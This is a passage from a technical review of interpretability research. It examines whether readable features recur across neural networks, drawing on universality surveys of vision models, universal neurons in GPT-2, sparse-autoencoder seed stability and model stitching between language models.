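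### Differences in design and training

Mahner and colleagues found little sign that universal dimensions came from one popular architecture or dataset. If they had, they would reflect engineers' choices more than the features networks tend to learn. Among 64 networks that learned the same classification task, architecture had no significant effect on average universality. Neither the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.08) nor accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs (−0.04), predicted average universality across models. Training on the much larger ImageNet-21K made no difference either.

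One comparison is relevant to the objection that networks learn human concepts because people supply the labels and captions. Nine transformers were trained on the same 15 million pictures, some with captions, some without and some with a mixture of methods. Those trained only on pictures paired with captions had somewhat lower universality than the others, though the difference wasn't significant. This is weak evidence because there were so few models, but if captions were responsible for the shared dimensions, one would expect the models trained only with captions to have higher universality.

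The training task did matter in one comparison of 23 networks with identical architecture and training pictures. Networks that learned to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those that learned low-level tasks such as removing noise had the least universal ones. All 23 scored well below the typical model in the collection. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Their results fit that conclusion, but several of their comparisons are too small to rule out moderate effects.

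The lack of a link with accuracy is surprising, because Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models have more similar representations. But they compared only each picture's few nearest neighbours, whereas fifty dimensions spread over 22,248 photographs describe much broader groups. Both results could be right, since Gröger and colleagues, using corrected scores, also found that capability was linked mainly to local agreement.

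### Neurons that recur in language models

For language models, the main survey is older and covers single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They ran each on 100 million tokens and computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the other four. With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will correlate by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which preserves the layer's information but destroys the identity of its neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

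$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\, \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\, \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with mixed neuron $j$. If a neuron's best matches in the four models average 0.8 and its best matches among the mixed neurons average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

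Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The proportion was nearly the same in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT2-small. These proportions are low for models that differ only in random seed, although the models may also share features that no single neuron represents.

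The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. After inspecting many by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of a neuron's variation each test explained. Most of the neurons they could classify fell into a few families:

- Unigram neurons, the most common type, respond to one particular word or part of a word. Among them are "alphabet" neurons, which respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. There were universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters.
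- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for instance if it contains a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text the model has read.
- Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics and contexts, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada.

Some universal neurons are easier to describe by their effects. In the later layers, nearly all of these neurons raise or lower the probability of a recognisable group of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Others mainly change how confident the prediction is, or turn an attention head off by directing its attention to the first token. Such neurons could look opaque in a detection test, like the reputation latent in Gemma 2 9B.

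Many of the shared neurons are unigram neurons, which weakens the result because models can share single-word features without having learned much. The syntax and semantic neurons are better evidence that models converge on more abstract features, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report how readability varies with universality within each neuron family.

They also didn't label the non-universal neurons in the same way, which is the biggest gap in the study. Suppose 90% of the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT2-medium are readable. If 5% of the other 97,051 are readable, 19% of readable neurons recur, compared with about 0.1% of opaque ones, which is a large advantage. If 90% of the others are readable, there is no advantage. The data on universal neurons alone are consistent with both cases.

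Summary statistics make the second case unlikely. Universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a detector for one specific thing. The other neurons' activations usually follow something close to a bell curve, as expected of a neuron that adds up many unrelated influences. This suggests that the non-universal neurons are harder to read, but the study did not include a systematic attempt to read them.

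### When universal neurons appear and what they do

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), examined five GPT2-small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. It scored each pair of models separately on five million tokens, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at the first checkpoint to 5.7% at the last. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers. Recurring neurons therefore form early and mostly keep their roles, so the matches are unlikely to be momentary coincidences.

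Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. Zeroing non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. This fits the earlier finding that universal neurons have larger weights, and it would mean that importance remains a serious confounder in language models, unlike in the vision survey.

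However, the size of the contrast is hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues write that they removed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total, but elsewhere they describe these neurons as controls and give no count. A language model that worked almost normally without 95% of its neurons would be remarkable. If the controls were a smaller sample, the result is more plausible but is weaker evidence about the rest of the network. Universal neurons probably matter more than the average neuron, but the experiment doesn't establish how much more.

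### More capable models are not easier to read

If networks converge on readable features as they become more capable, then more capable networks should be easier to read, but studies that compare whole models have not found this. Zimmermann and colleagues chose their nine vision models partly to test it. The smallest, GoogLeNet, was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, while the largest had 89 million. Some of the others had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million, and ImageNet accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. People predicted what activates a unit about equally well in all nine models, and none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Models whose decisions were more like people's weren't easier to read either.

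The method had a flaw that affects comparisons between models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating example images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the weakly activating images showed them what the unit does not respond to. When scores are measured from these baselines instead of from 50%, the transformer becomes the more interpretable of the two, reversing the original order. The finding that scale brings no large improvement may still hold, but small differences between models in the original study mean little.

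Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and selected latents that mattered for the models' predictions on a shared set of images. Participants saw examples of what activates a latent. In one task they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active, and in the other they described the latent in words. The final analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

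Two of the six models were trained on ordinary classification. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for general use, and they did better on ImageNet. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the larger classifier scored 86. The foundation models DINOv3 and CLIP scored about 80, and DINOv2 and SigLIP about 71. The larger classifier also beat all four on how well people's descriptions fitted the images and how well people agreed with one another. People's confidence was a poor guide, since it was highest for DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking task.

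None of the correlations between interpretability and performance was significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. For classification and segmentation (outlining the objects in an image), all the estimates were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible. The study does contradict the idea that readability improves automatically as models get better.

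This is compatible with the link that Mahner and colleagues found. They compared dimensions, mostly within the same models, and a model can share its most readable dimensions with others while having many unreadable ones of its own. The level of detail also differs, with 50 broad dimensions per model in one study and several hundred finer latents in the other. But the results weaken the theoretical argument. Capability predicted neither a model's average universality in the larger survey nor its readability in the smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect future models to become more readable simply because they converge.

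### Brains, human judgments and human choices

Across the six transformers, readability correlated with how closely a model's measures of broad similarity matched people's judgments, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The correlation with the clicking score was 0.84. Agreement with people about fine visual detail did not correlate with readability. Mahner and colleagues found a similar result for universality. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted about 4.6 million human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76. When they split each model's dimensions into halves, the more universal half predicted 42% of choices and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

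Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (0.74). *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) had earlier found that the structure vision networks share matches responses in the human visual cortex more closely than the structure peculiar to single models does. It didn't establish what the shared structure contains, but the newer ratings suggest that it consists largely of nameable concepts.

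These results fit the view that brains and networks pick up the same regularities in the world. When Mahner and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each model's dimensions follow object categories, the correlation with macaque activity was unchanged and the correlation with human judgments fell to 0.58, so categories alone don't explain the link. However, untrained networks that shared more dimensions with one another also predicted human judgments better (0.67), though the macaque data showed no such relationship. Some of the agreement with people may therefore come from the photographs and the architectures.

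Only one comparison in the survey involved changing the models. Mahner and colleagues took nine models that other researchers had trained further to imitate a teacher model that matched human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.20 to 0.26 on average. The increase is unlikely to come just from the nine models copying the same teacher, because the scores measure agreement with the original collection. So making a model's similarities more human probably makes its dimensions more universal. This does not show that readability makes features universal, because the training changed many things at once. The researchers also tested whether the new models agreed better with people and monkeys, but not whether their dimensions were easier to read.

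Human choices influence these surveys beyond the ratings. People chose the photographs, which show objects with common names, and built most of the models for tasks that people care about. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge both biases, which could substantially affect the results. In their survey, a network trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, about half that of an otherwise identical network trained on varied objects. The face network may well have readable features for the shape of a jaw or the direction of a gaze, but photographs of hammers and bananas would hardly activate them. Few models in the collection would have matching features either, and a dimension's score depends on those matches.

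The method could also miss patterns that people can't see. Distances between activations mostly reflect the features that vary most across the photographs, so a faint but predictive pattern might affect them too little to be captured in the 50 dimensions. Few of the most universal dimensions are unreadable, which shows that networks share few opaque features large enough to be captured, but not whether they share smaller ones.

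Such a survey also measures agreement between models, not performance on new data. A dimension that groups food in tidy, centred pictures might recur in every model and still fail to pick out a sandwich on a crowded desk. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with cluttered backgrounds and unusual viewpoints, and the models' ranking by average universality stayed roughly the same (a correlation of 0.81). But they extracted new dimensions from these photographs rather than testing the original ones on them.

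## Retraining and sharing sparse dictionaries: does a readable feature come back?

The surveys compared networks that differ in many ways at once. A narrower test trains several SAEs on the activations of one network, changing only the random seed that sets each SAE's starting weights. The network's own features are the same every time, so if a latent appears in one SAE but not in another, the difference must be at least partly due to the SAEs. If a latent doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained on the same network, we can hardly expect to find it in a different network.

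### The seed test

Two SAEs list their latents in different orders, so the first step is to pair them up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one block of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Every latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. For each kind of vector, an algorithm chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity,

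$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Paulo and Belrose called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. The similarities fell into a high cluster and a low one, so the threshold is less arbitrary than it looks.

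Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that 21% of latents were shared across three seeds for a small model of clinical records, and warns against treating single latents as robust biomarkers.

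To test whether the shared latents are the readable ones, Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe every latent in two of the SAEs and computed detection scores. Latents that appeared under more seeds scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found only once also scored high. For example, one SAE had a latent described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Such examples show that a single SAE can miss features that people would find clear, but not how common this is, because the researchers picked them for their contrast.

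The higher average could also be an effect of frequency, which this comparison does not correct for. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, although many unshared latents were active more often than the shared ones.

### Estimating each latent's chance of returning

With only two SAEs, a latent either returns or doesn't. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 allow a finer measure. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its 16,384 latents:

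$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}.$$

A latent's probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs in which it has a match, so a latent with a match in 57 of them has a probability of 0.60. The matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it uses only decoder vectors and lets several latents match the same partner. However, strict one-to-one matching selected almost the same latents. The mean probability was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of latents were stable (a probability of at least 0.95), and 10% were unstable (at most 0.05).

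These proportions depend on the SAE's design. In an SAE with the older sparsity penalty, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variation in activations instead of 89%. More training helps only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The proportion of latents with a perfect detection score was about 4.5 times as high among stable latents as among unstable ones. That sounds like a large advantage, but a perfect score is a crude measure here. Each score comes from 14 passages, 12 of them chosen because of the latent's activations and two chosen at random, so one mistake is enough to lose it. The same paper gives the number of latents in each group that scored above 0.7. Combined with the group sizes, this yields a rough estimate of how much likelier a readable latent is to return:

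| Detection score | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Stable share of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 6,547 | 1,020 | 87% |
| 0.7 or below | about 2,000 | about 590 | 77% |

By this estimate, readable latents return more often, but by only about ten percentage points, and most of the low-scoring latents in these groups also return. The true gap could be larger, because noisy scores put some latents in the wrong row. It could also be smaller, because the bottom row would include any latents that never received a score.

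The subject of a latent's description predicts stability much better than the latent's score does. Among latents that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words starting with "wr", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 fifty labelled descriptions from each group, without telling it what the labels meant, and it classified 88 of 100 new ones correctly. On the estimates in the table, a rule that called every latent above 0.7 stable and every other latent unstable would be right only about 57% of the time on equal numbers of stable and unstable latents. The unstable latents for word fragments are readable, since anyone can check whether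 a word starts with "wr", but they don't come back after retraining.

This fits the common-cause hypothesis, with content as the cause, but frequency could still explain part of the pattern because the unstable latents are active less often. Gerasimov and colleagues corrected for frequency by deleting four unstable latents for every stable one, and deleting the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. Nobody made the same correction for readability, so we don't know whether a rare stable latent is easier to describe than an equally rare unstable one.

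### Two checks on the artefact hypothesis

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the SAE latents could still get high detection scores, but the share of stable latents collapsed. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent will return. The result also counts against the idea that readable latents return only because SAEs easily find single words, since such latents should then return in a random network too.

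Delisle and Tan's work on models with a few enormous activations gives the artefact hypothesis better support. Removing the dominant direction made the most important latents return far more often and, in most of the affected models, made them easier to describe. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, a measure of how well descriptions predicted the activity of the 100 most important latents rose from 0.55 to 0.73, where chance is 0.5. With the describing and scoring models swapped, it rose less, from 0.67 to 0.74. Here a single defect in the dictionary had made latents both hard to read and hard to reproduce. Description scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, where the defect had been milder or absent.

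### The same information along different directions

A latent can fail to return even though the second SAE has kept all of its information. Suppose three properties lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space. One SAE learns the axes, and another learns the rows of

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so the rows span the same space as the axes. The cosine similarity between an axis and a row is one of the matrix's entries, either −1/3 or 2/3. The best match is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 no latent counts as recovered.

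Take an input in which the properties have strengths 2, 2 and 1. The first SAE represents it with latents of strength 2, 2 and 1. The second uses strengths 4/3, 4/3 and 7/3, and its three directions add up to the same vector, so the reconstruction error is identical. The sparsity penalty is also identical, because both SAEs use three active latents with a total strength of 5. Training therefore doesn't favor either one. The first property is still easy to read from the second SAE: (−4/3 + 2 × 4/3 + 2 × 7/3)/3 = 2.

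The data can distinguish the two SAEs if the properties also occur separately. For an input with only the first property, at strength 3, the second SAE would need latent strengths of −1, 2 and 2, but a latent's strength can't be negative. The two SAEs fit equally well only if no property is ever more than twice as strong as the other two combined. Gerasimov and colleagues call this problem basis ambiguity. It should therefore mostly affect features that tend to occur together or are packed into a few dimensions.

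Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test what happens when features crowd into a few dimensions. Of 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs recovered the plane. In GPT-2, the main directions among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own directions did. However, the region these directions span effectively has 59 to 65% as many dimensions as the full space, so many features could differ within it. The artificial data show that basis ambiguity is enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent.

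Basis ambiguity could also link readability to recurrence, as in the artefact hypothesis. In the example, the second SAE's first latent responds to the second and third properties, and the first property inhibits it. That combination is probably harder to describe than any one property. The seed test therefore underestimates how much information recurs, and may do so most for latents that look opaque.

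### Good performance without the same features

If different dictionaries can perform equally well, an SAE's performance is weak evidence of whether its latents are reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is not true in the three-dimensional example.

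Their experiments varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well with 25 million tokens as with 500 million, and the gap was modest even at 5 million. The latents needed much more data to settle. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, a TopK-style SAE shared 2% of its latents with the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For an SAE with the older penalty, the share rose from 28% to 47%. Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the TopK-style latents. Many latents therefore had a recognisable counterpart long before the two pointed in nearly the same direction.

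Description scores did not rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. A dictionary can therefore become more reproducible without becoming more readable. But these scores are averages over whole dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether the latents that returned were more readable than those that didn't, which is the comparison needed here.

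### Matching latents in different language models

Researchers match latents from two models either by carrying SAE weights across with a stitch or by comparing the inputs on which the latents are active. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used the second method on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state. Both models were trained on the same text. For every Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

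The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.68, compared with less than 0.20 for a random SAE. A second Pythia model with a different seed gave 0.73, and a second SAE on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. The Mamba result is 0.32 short of a perfect match, but a gap of about 0.19 appears even when only the SAE changes, so much of the apparent disagreement between architectures may come from differences between dictionaries.

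This study does compare readable and unreadable latents. GPT-4o judged whether the ten passages that most activated each latent had a consistent theme. The judgments differed on either side of a correlation of about 0.2. Latents below it were mostly uninterpretable, and they match Mamba no better than they match a random SAE. Wang and colleagues suggest that such latents may be noise from training the SAE or the model. If so, the artefact hypothesis would explain this part of the link. They also did not correct for frequency.

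In Pythia and Mamba, the latents that GPT-4o rated simplest matched best, such as those for single words, prefixes and punctuation marks, whereas in GPT-2 Gerasimov and colleagues found many word fragments among the latents that didn't return. The measure probably explains part of the difference, because two latents for an abstract theme can be active in the same passages but at different strengths, which lowers their correlation. The kind of retraining also matters. When Wang and colleagues changed only the SAE's seed, as in the GPT-2 study, the simplest latents matched slightly worse on average than those one step more complex. Simple features may be common to most models but hard for an SAE to divide up the same way each time it is trained.

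*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether matched latents have similar relations to one another in two models, for instance whether the direction for one emotion lies near those for other emotions in both. The researchers paired latents by correlation and compared their decoder vectors with a measure that ignores rotation. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. Groups of latents on a common subject also tended to match. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. However, a group for countries in two Gemma models did not match significantly better than chance.

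These scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs whose strongest tokens were spaces, line breaks, punctuation or end-of-text markers, because such pairs greatly lowered the similarity. They also required the remaining pairs to share a top token, and typically kept about 20% of all pairs. A latent for commas is easy to describe, so the first filter separates latents by content rather than readability. The higher similarity after filtering therefore doesn't show that readable latents transfer better. The study did not compare readable latents with opaque ones.

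### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Another approach avoids matching by training one dictionary for several models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) gave each of three vision models its own encoder and decoder but a shared set of 6,144 latents. At each training step, one model's encoder turned a batch of images into latent strengths, and every decoder was trained to rebuild its own model's activations from them. This pushes each latent to mean the same thing in every model.

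Over a thousand latents were active about equally often in all three models, including ones for colours, curves, dog faces and bolts. Some latents were active almost only for DINOv2 but were also readable, responding to lines that converge towards a vanishing point or to scenes tilted to one side. Readable features can therefore be specific to one model. DINOv2 may have these because it learned by matching different views of the same image. Thasarathan and colleagues did not measure whether shared latents were more readable than others. When they compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained separately on each model, they found counterparts for only 23 to 38% of its latents, even at a lenient threshold of 0.5.

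*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It selects the active latents using all four models together, but during half of the training it uses only one, chosen at random, so that the dictionary also works with one model at a time. The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variation in activations on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. A latent's activation strengths in two models typically had a correlation of 0.79, even when the active latents were selected separately for each model.

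Descriptions also carried over between models. Ognev and colleagues kept descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models, and these averaged 0.85 across all four. Clarity scores correlated at about 0.93 between models, so a latent that was easy to describe in one was usually easy to describe in the others. Faithfulness scores, which concern a latent's effect on the output, correlated at only 0.37. A latent may respond to the same property in two models but affect their outputs differently, so a description of when it is active is safer to reuse than a prediction of what it will do.

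Most latents had no clear description. With one description per latent, only about 11% of the combinations of latent and model reached the clarity threshold, similar to the 4 to 10% for separate SAEs. Yet the typical latent's strengths were closely correlated across the four models. Latents evidently don't need to be readable to be shared, at least when training encourages sharing. Ognev and colleagues don't report whether the readable minority had higher correlations than the rest, a comparison that would have tested the question directly.

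### Does importance explain what comes back?

The studies disagree about whether important features return more often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents account for most of the dictionary's contribution in GPT-2. In the shared vision dictionary, a latent's importance had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of image patches on which it was active in all three models at once. Among latents with at least a thousand such patches, the correlation was 0.89. But in the survey of 162 vision models, the correlation between universality and importance was about zero.

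The result for the shared dictionary is weaker than it looks, because both of its quantities depend on frequency. Thasarathan and colleagues define a latent's importance from its average strength over all patches:

$$\text{importance}_k = \lVert \, \bar{z}_k \, d_k \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar{z}_k$ is the average strength and $d_k$ is the latent's direction in the model. Suppose two latents have equally long directions and the same strength when active, but one is active on 10% of patches and the other on 1%. The first has ten times the average strength and so a hundred times the importance. It also has about ten times as many patches on which all three models can agree. The two measures would rise together even if frequent and rare latents were equally universal.

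The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence because it measures damage and accounts for frequency, but it compares the two extremes. Delisle and Tan found that the rank correlation between importance and recurrence across all latents was only 0.11 to 0.19 in every model they tested. The ten most important latents still had a moderate advantage after the researchers removed the dominant direction, returning at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the dictionary as a whole.

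The vision survey may have found no link between importance and recurrence because it had no unimportant features to compare. It used only 50 dimensions per model, so each had to account for a noticeable share of the similarities between photographs. An SAE with 16,384 latents includes many that are rare and contribute almost nothing, and if these seldom return, that alone produces a correlation. The survey also measured importance by the similarities between photographs and not by the model's output, so the two kinds of study could both be right. In that case, importance would help explain why an SAE's least important latents don't return, but not why the readable dimensions recur more often in the vision survey.

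## Mapping features from one model into another

When researchers retrained sparse dictionaries, many latents had no counterpart in the new dictionary, even when it kept the same information along other directions. Mapping a feature's direction into a second model and testing it there avoids the need for a matching latent. If interpretable features transfer better, they should keep more of their effect after mapping than opaque features that matter just as much to the original model.

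### How stitching works

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 to compare networks that process images, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it further in 2021. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, follow the 2021 version, which has four steps:

1. Cut two trained networks at a chosen layer. Keep the first part of network A, the sender, and the last part of network B, the receiver.
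2. Put a small untrained layer, the stitch, between them. Restrict it to a linear map plus a constant, so that it can do little computation of its own.
3. Freeze both parts and train only the stitch, so that the combined network gives the right answers.
4. Test the combined network on new data. If it is at least as accurate as B alone, the networks count as compatible at that layer.

Bansal and colleagues argued that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail this test. If so, passing it would be good evidence of shared features. But *Model Stitching* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) found that a stitch from a late layer of one small network into a much earlier layer of another could reach high accuracy. Early and late layers normally do different work, so shared features are an unlikely explanation. Hernandez and colleagues still considered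 the test meaningful, reasoning that two representations that can serve similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information.

### Stitches between networks that use different information

Smith and colleagues tested that assumption with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In their main set of images, each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so a network could classify by either shape or colour. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on patches of plain colour with no digits. They stitched the colour network into the shape network and trained the stitch on the main set. The combination was more accurate than the shape network alone, so by the usual standard the two networks were compatible.

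To rule out the possibility that the colour network had let some information about shape through, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images used for the stitch as well. The receiver had learned greyscale digits and classified them with 99.0% accuracy. When it received plain colours through the stitch, it gave the matching digit 100% of the time. Stitching also worked without a sender. The researchers drew ten random vectors, one for each digit, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and stitched these into a network that recognised digits by shape.

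Some linear algebra makes this less surprising. Let $m_0, \dots, m_9$ be the average activations that the sender produces for the ten classes, and let $t_0, \dots, t_9$ be activations that make the receiver answer "0" to "9". Ten vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, and in that case there is a matrix $P$ with

$$P\,m_k = t_k \qquad \text{for every } k,$$

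whatever the targets are. Training only has to find such a matrix. Its success means that the sender keeps ten classes apart and the receiver can give ten answers, but it doesn't mean that red in one network corresponds to roundness in the other.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to the standard procedure, which ignores the networks' invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's response the same. A colour network, for example, responds the same way to a red 0 and a red 7. The paper argues that a stitch trained on the final answers can succeed too easily, by exploiting irregularities in how the receiver reaches its answers. Training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations can be too strict, because it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore. As a compromise, the paper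 matches the receiver's activations at the layers after the stitch, up to the second-to-last layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simpler safeguard, which is to stitch from a network with random weights to measure how much the stitch learns by itself.

The main studies of language models fit their maps to activations instead of answers. They run both models on the same text and fit the map to predict B's activations from A's, without using any labels for the feature of interest. The trick with ten random vectors no longer works, because noise unrelated to the text can't predict B's activations. But correlated cues are still a problem. If colour and shape always go together in the data used to fit the map, the map can still turn a direction for colour in A into a direction for shape in B. The mapped direction would then work only on data where colour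 and shape still go together.

### Moving a whole dictionary

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped activations between a smaller and a larger model of the same family: two Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and two Gemma-2 models. They trained a map in each direction. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' residual-stream activations for the same token, the maps are

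$$T_\uparrow(x_A) = P_\uparrow x_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(x_B) = P_\downarrow x_B + b_\downarrow ,$$

and the loss for that token is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L ={}& \mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(x_A),\, x_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(x_B),\, x_A) \\
&+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x_A)),\, x_A) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(x_B)),\, x_B).
\end{aligned}
$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The top line trains each map to predict the other model's activations. The bottom line, weighted by $\alpha$, trains the maps so that activations mapped to the other model and back stay close to the originals. The larger model's activations can't be recovered perfectly this way because the smaller model has fewer dimensions.

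To check the maps, Chen and colleagues ran a text partway through one model, mapped the result into the other, and finished there. When GPT-2 small fed into GPT-2 medium, the average loss on the next token was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The map evidently preserved most of what the small model had computed but couldn't supply anything more. The Gemma pair did worse, with a loss of 3.28 when going from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

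The two maps are enough to move an SAE. One maps an activation of B down to A, applies A's encoder and decoder, and maps the result back up. Writing out the encoder gives

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(P_\downarrow x_B + b_\downarrow) + b_E\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E P_\downarrow\, x_B + (W_E b_\downarrow + b_E)\big).$$

This has the form of an ordinary encoder for B, and the decoder works out in the same way. The new SAE's weights are therefore

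$$W_E' = W_E P_\downarrow, \quad b_E' = W_E b_\downarrow + b_E, \quad W_D' = P_\uparrow W_D, \quad b_D' = P_\uparrow b_D + b_\uparrow .$$

Each latent's direction $d$ becomes $P_\uparrow d$. The moved SAEs beat random ones but fell well short of SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that all their directions lie in a subspace of B's activation space with no more dimensions than A's, so they miss anything B represents outside it.

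The moved weights are more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. That figure includes the computation used to train the stitch but assumes that an SAE for the smaller model already exists. For small dictionaries, training the stitch takes more computation than it saves. Latents that started from the moved weights also changed direction less during training, which suggests that many of them began near a feature of the larger model.

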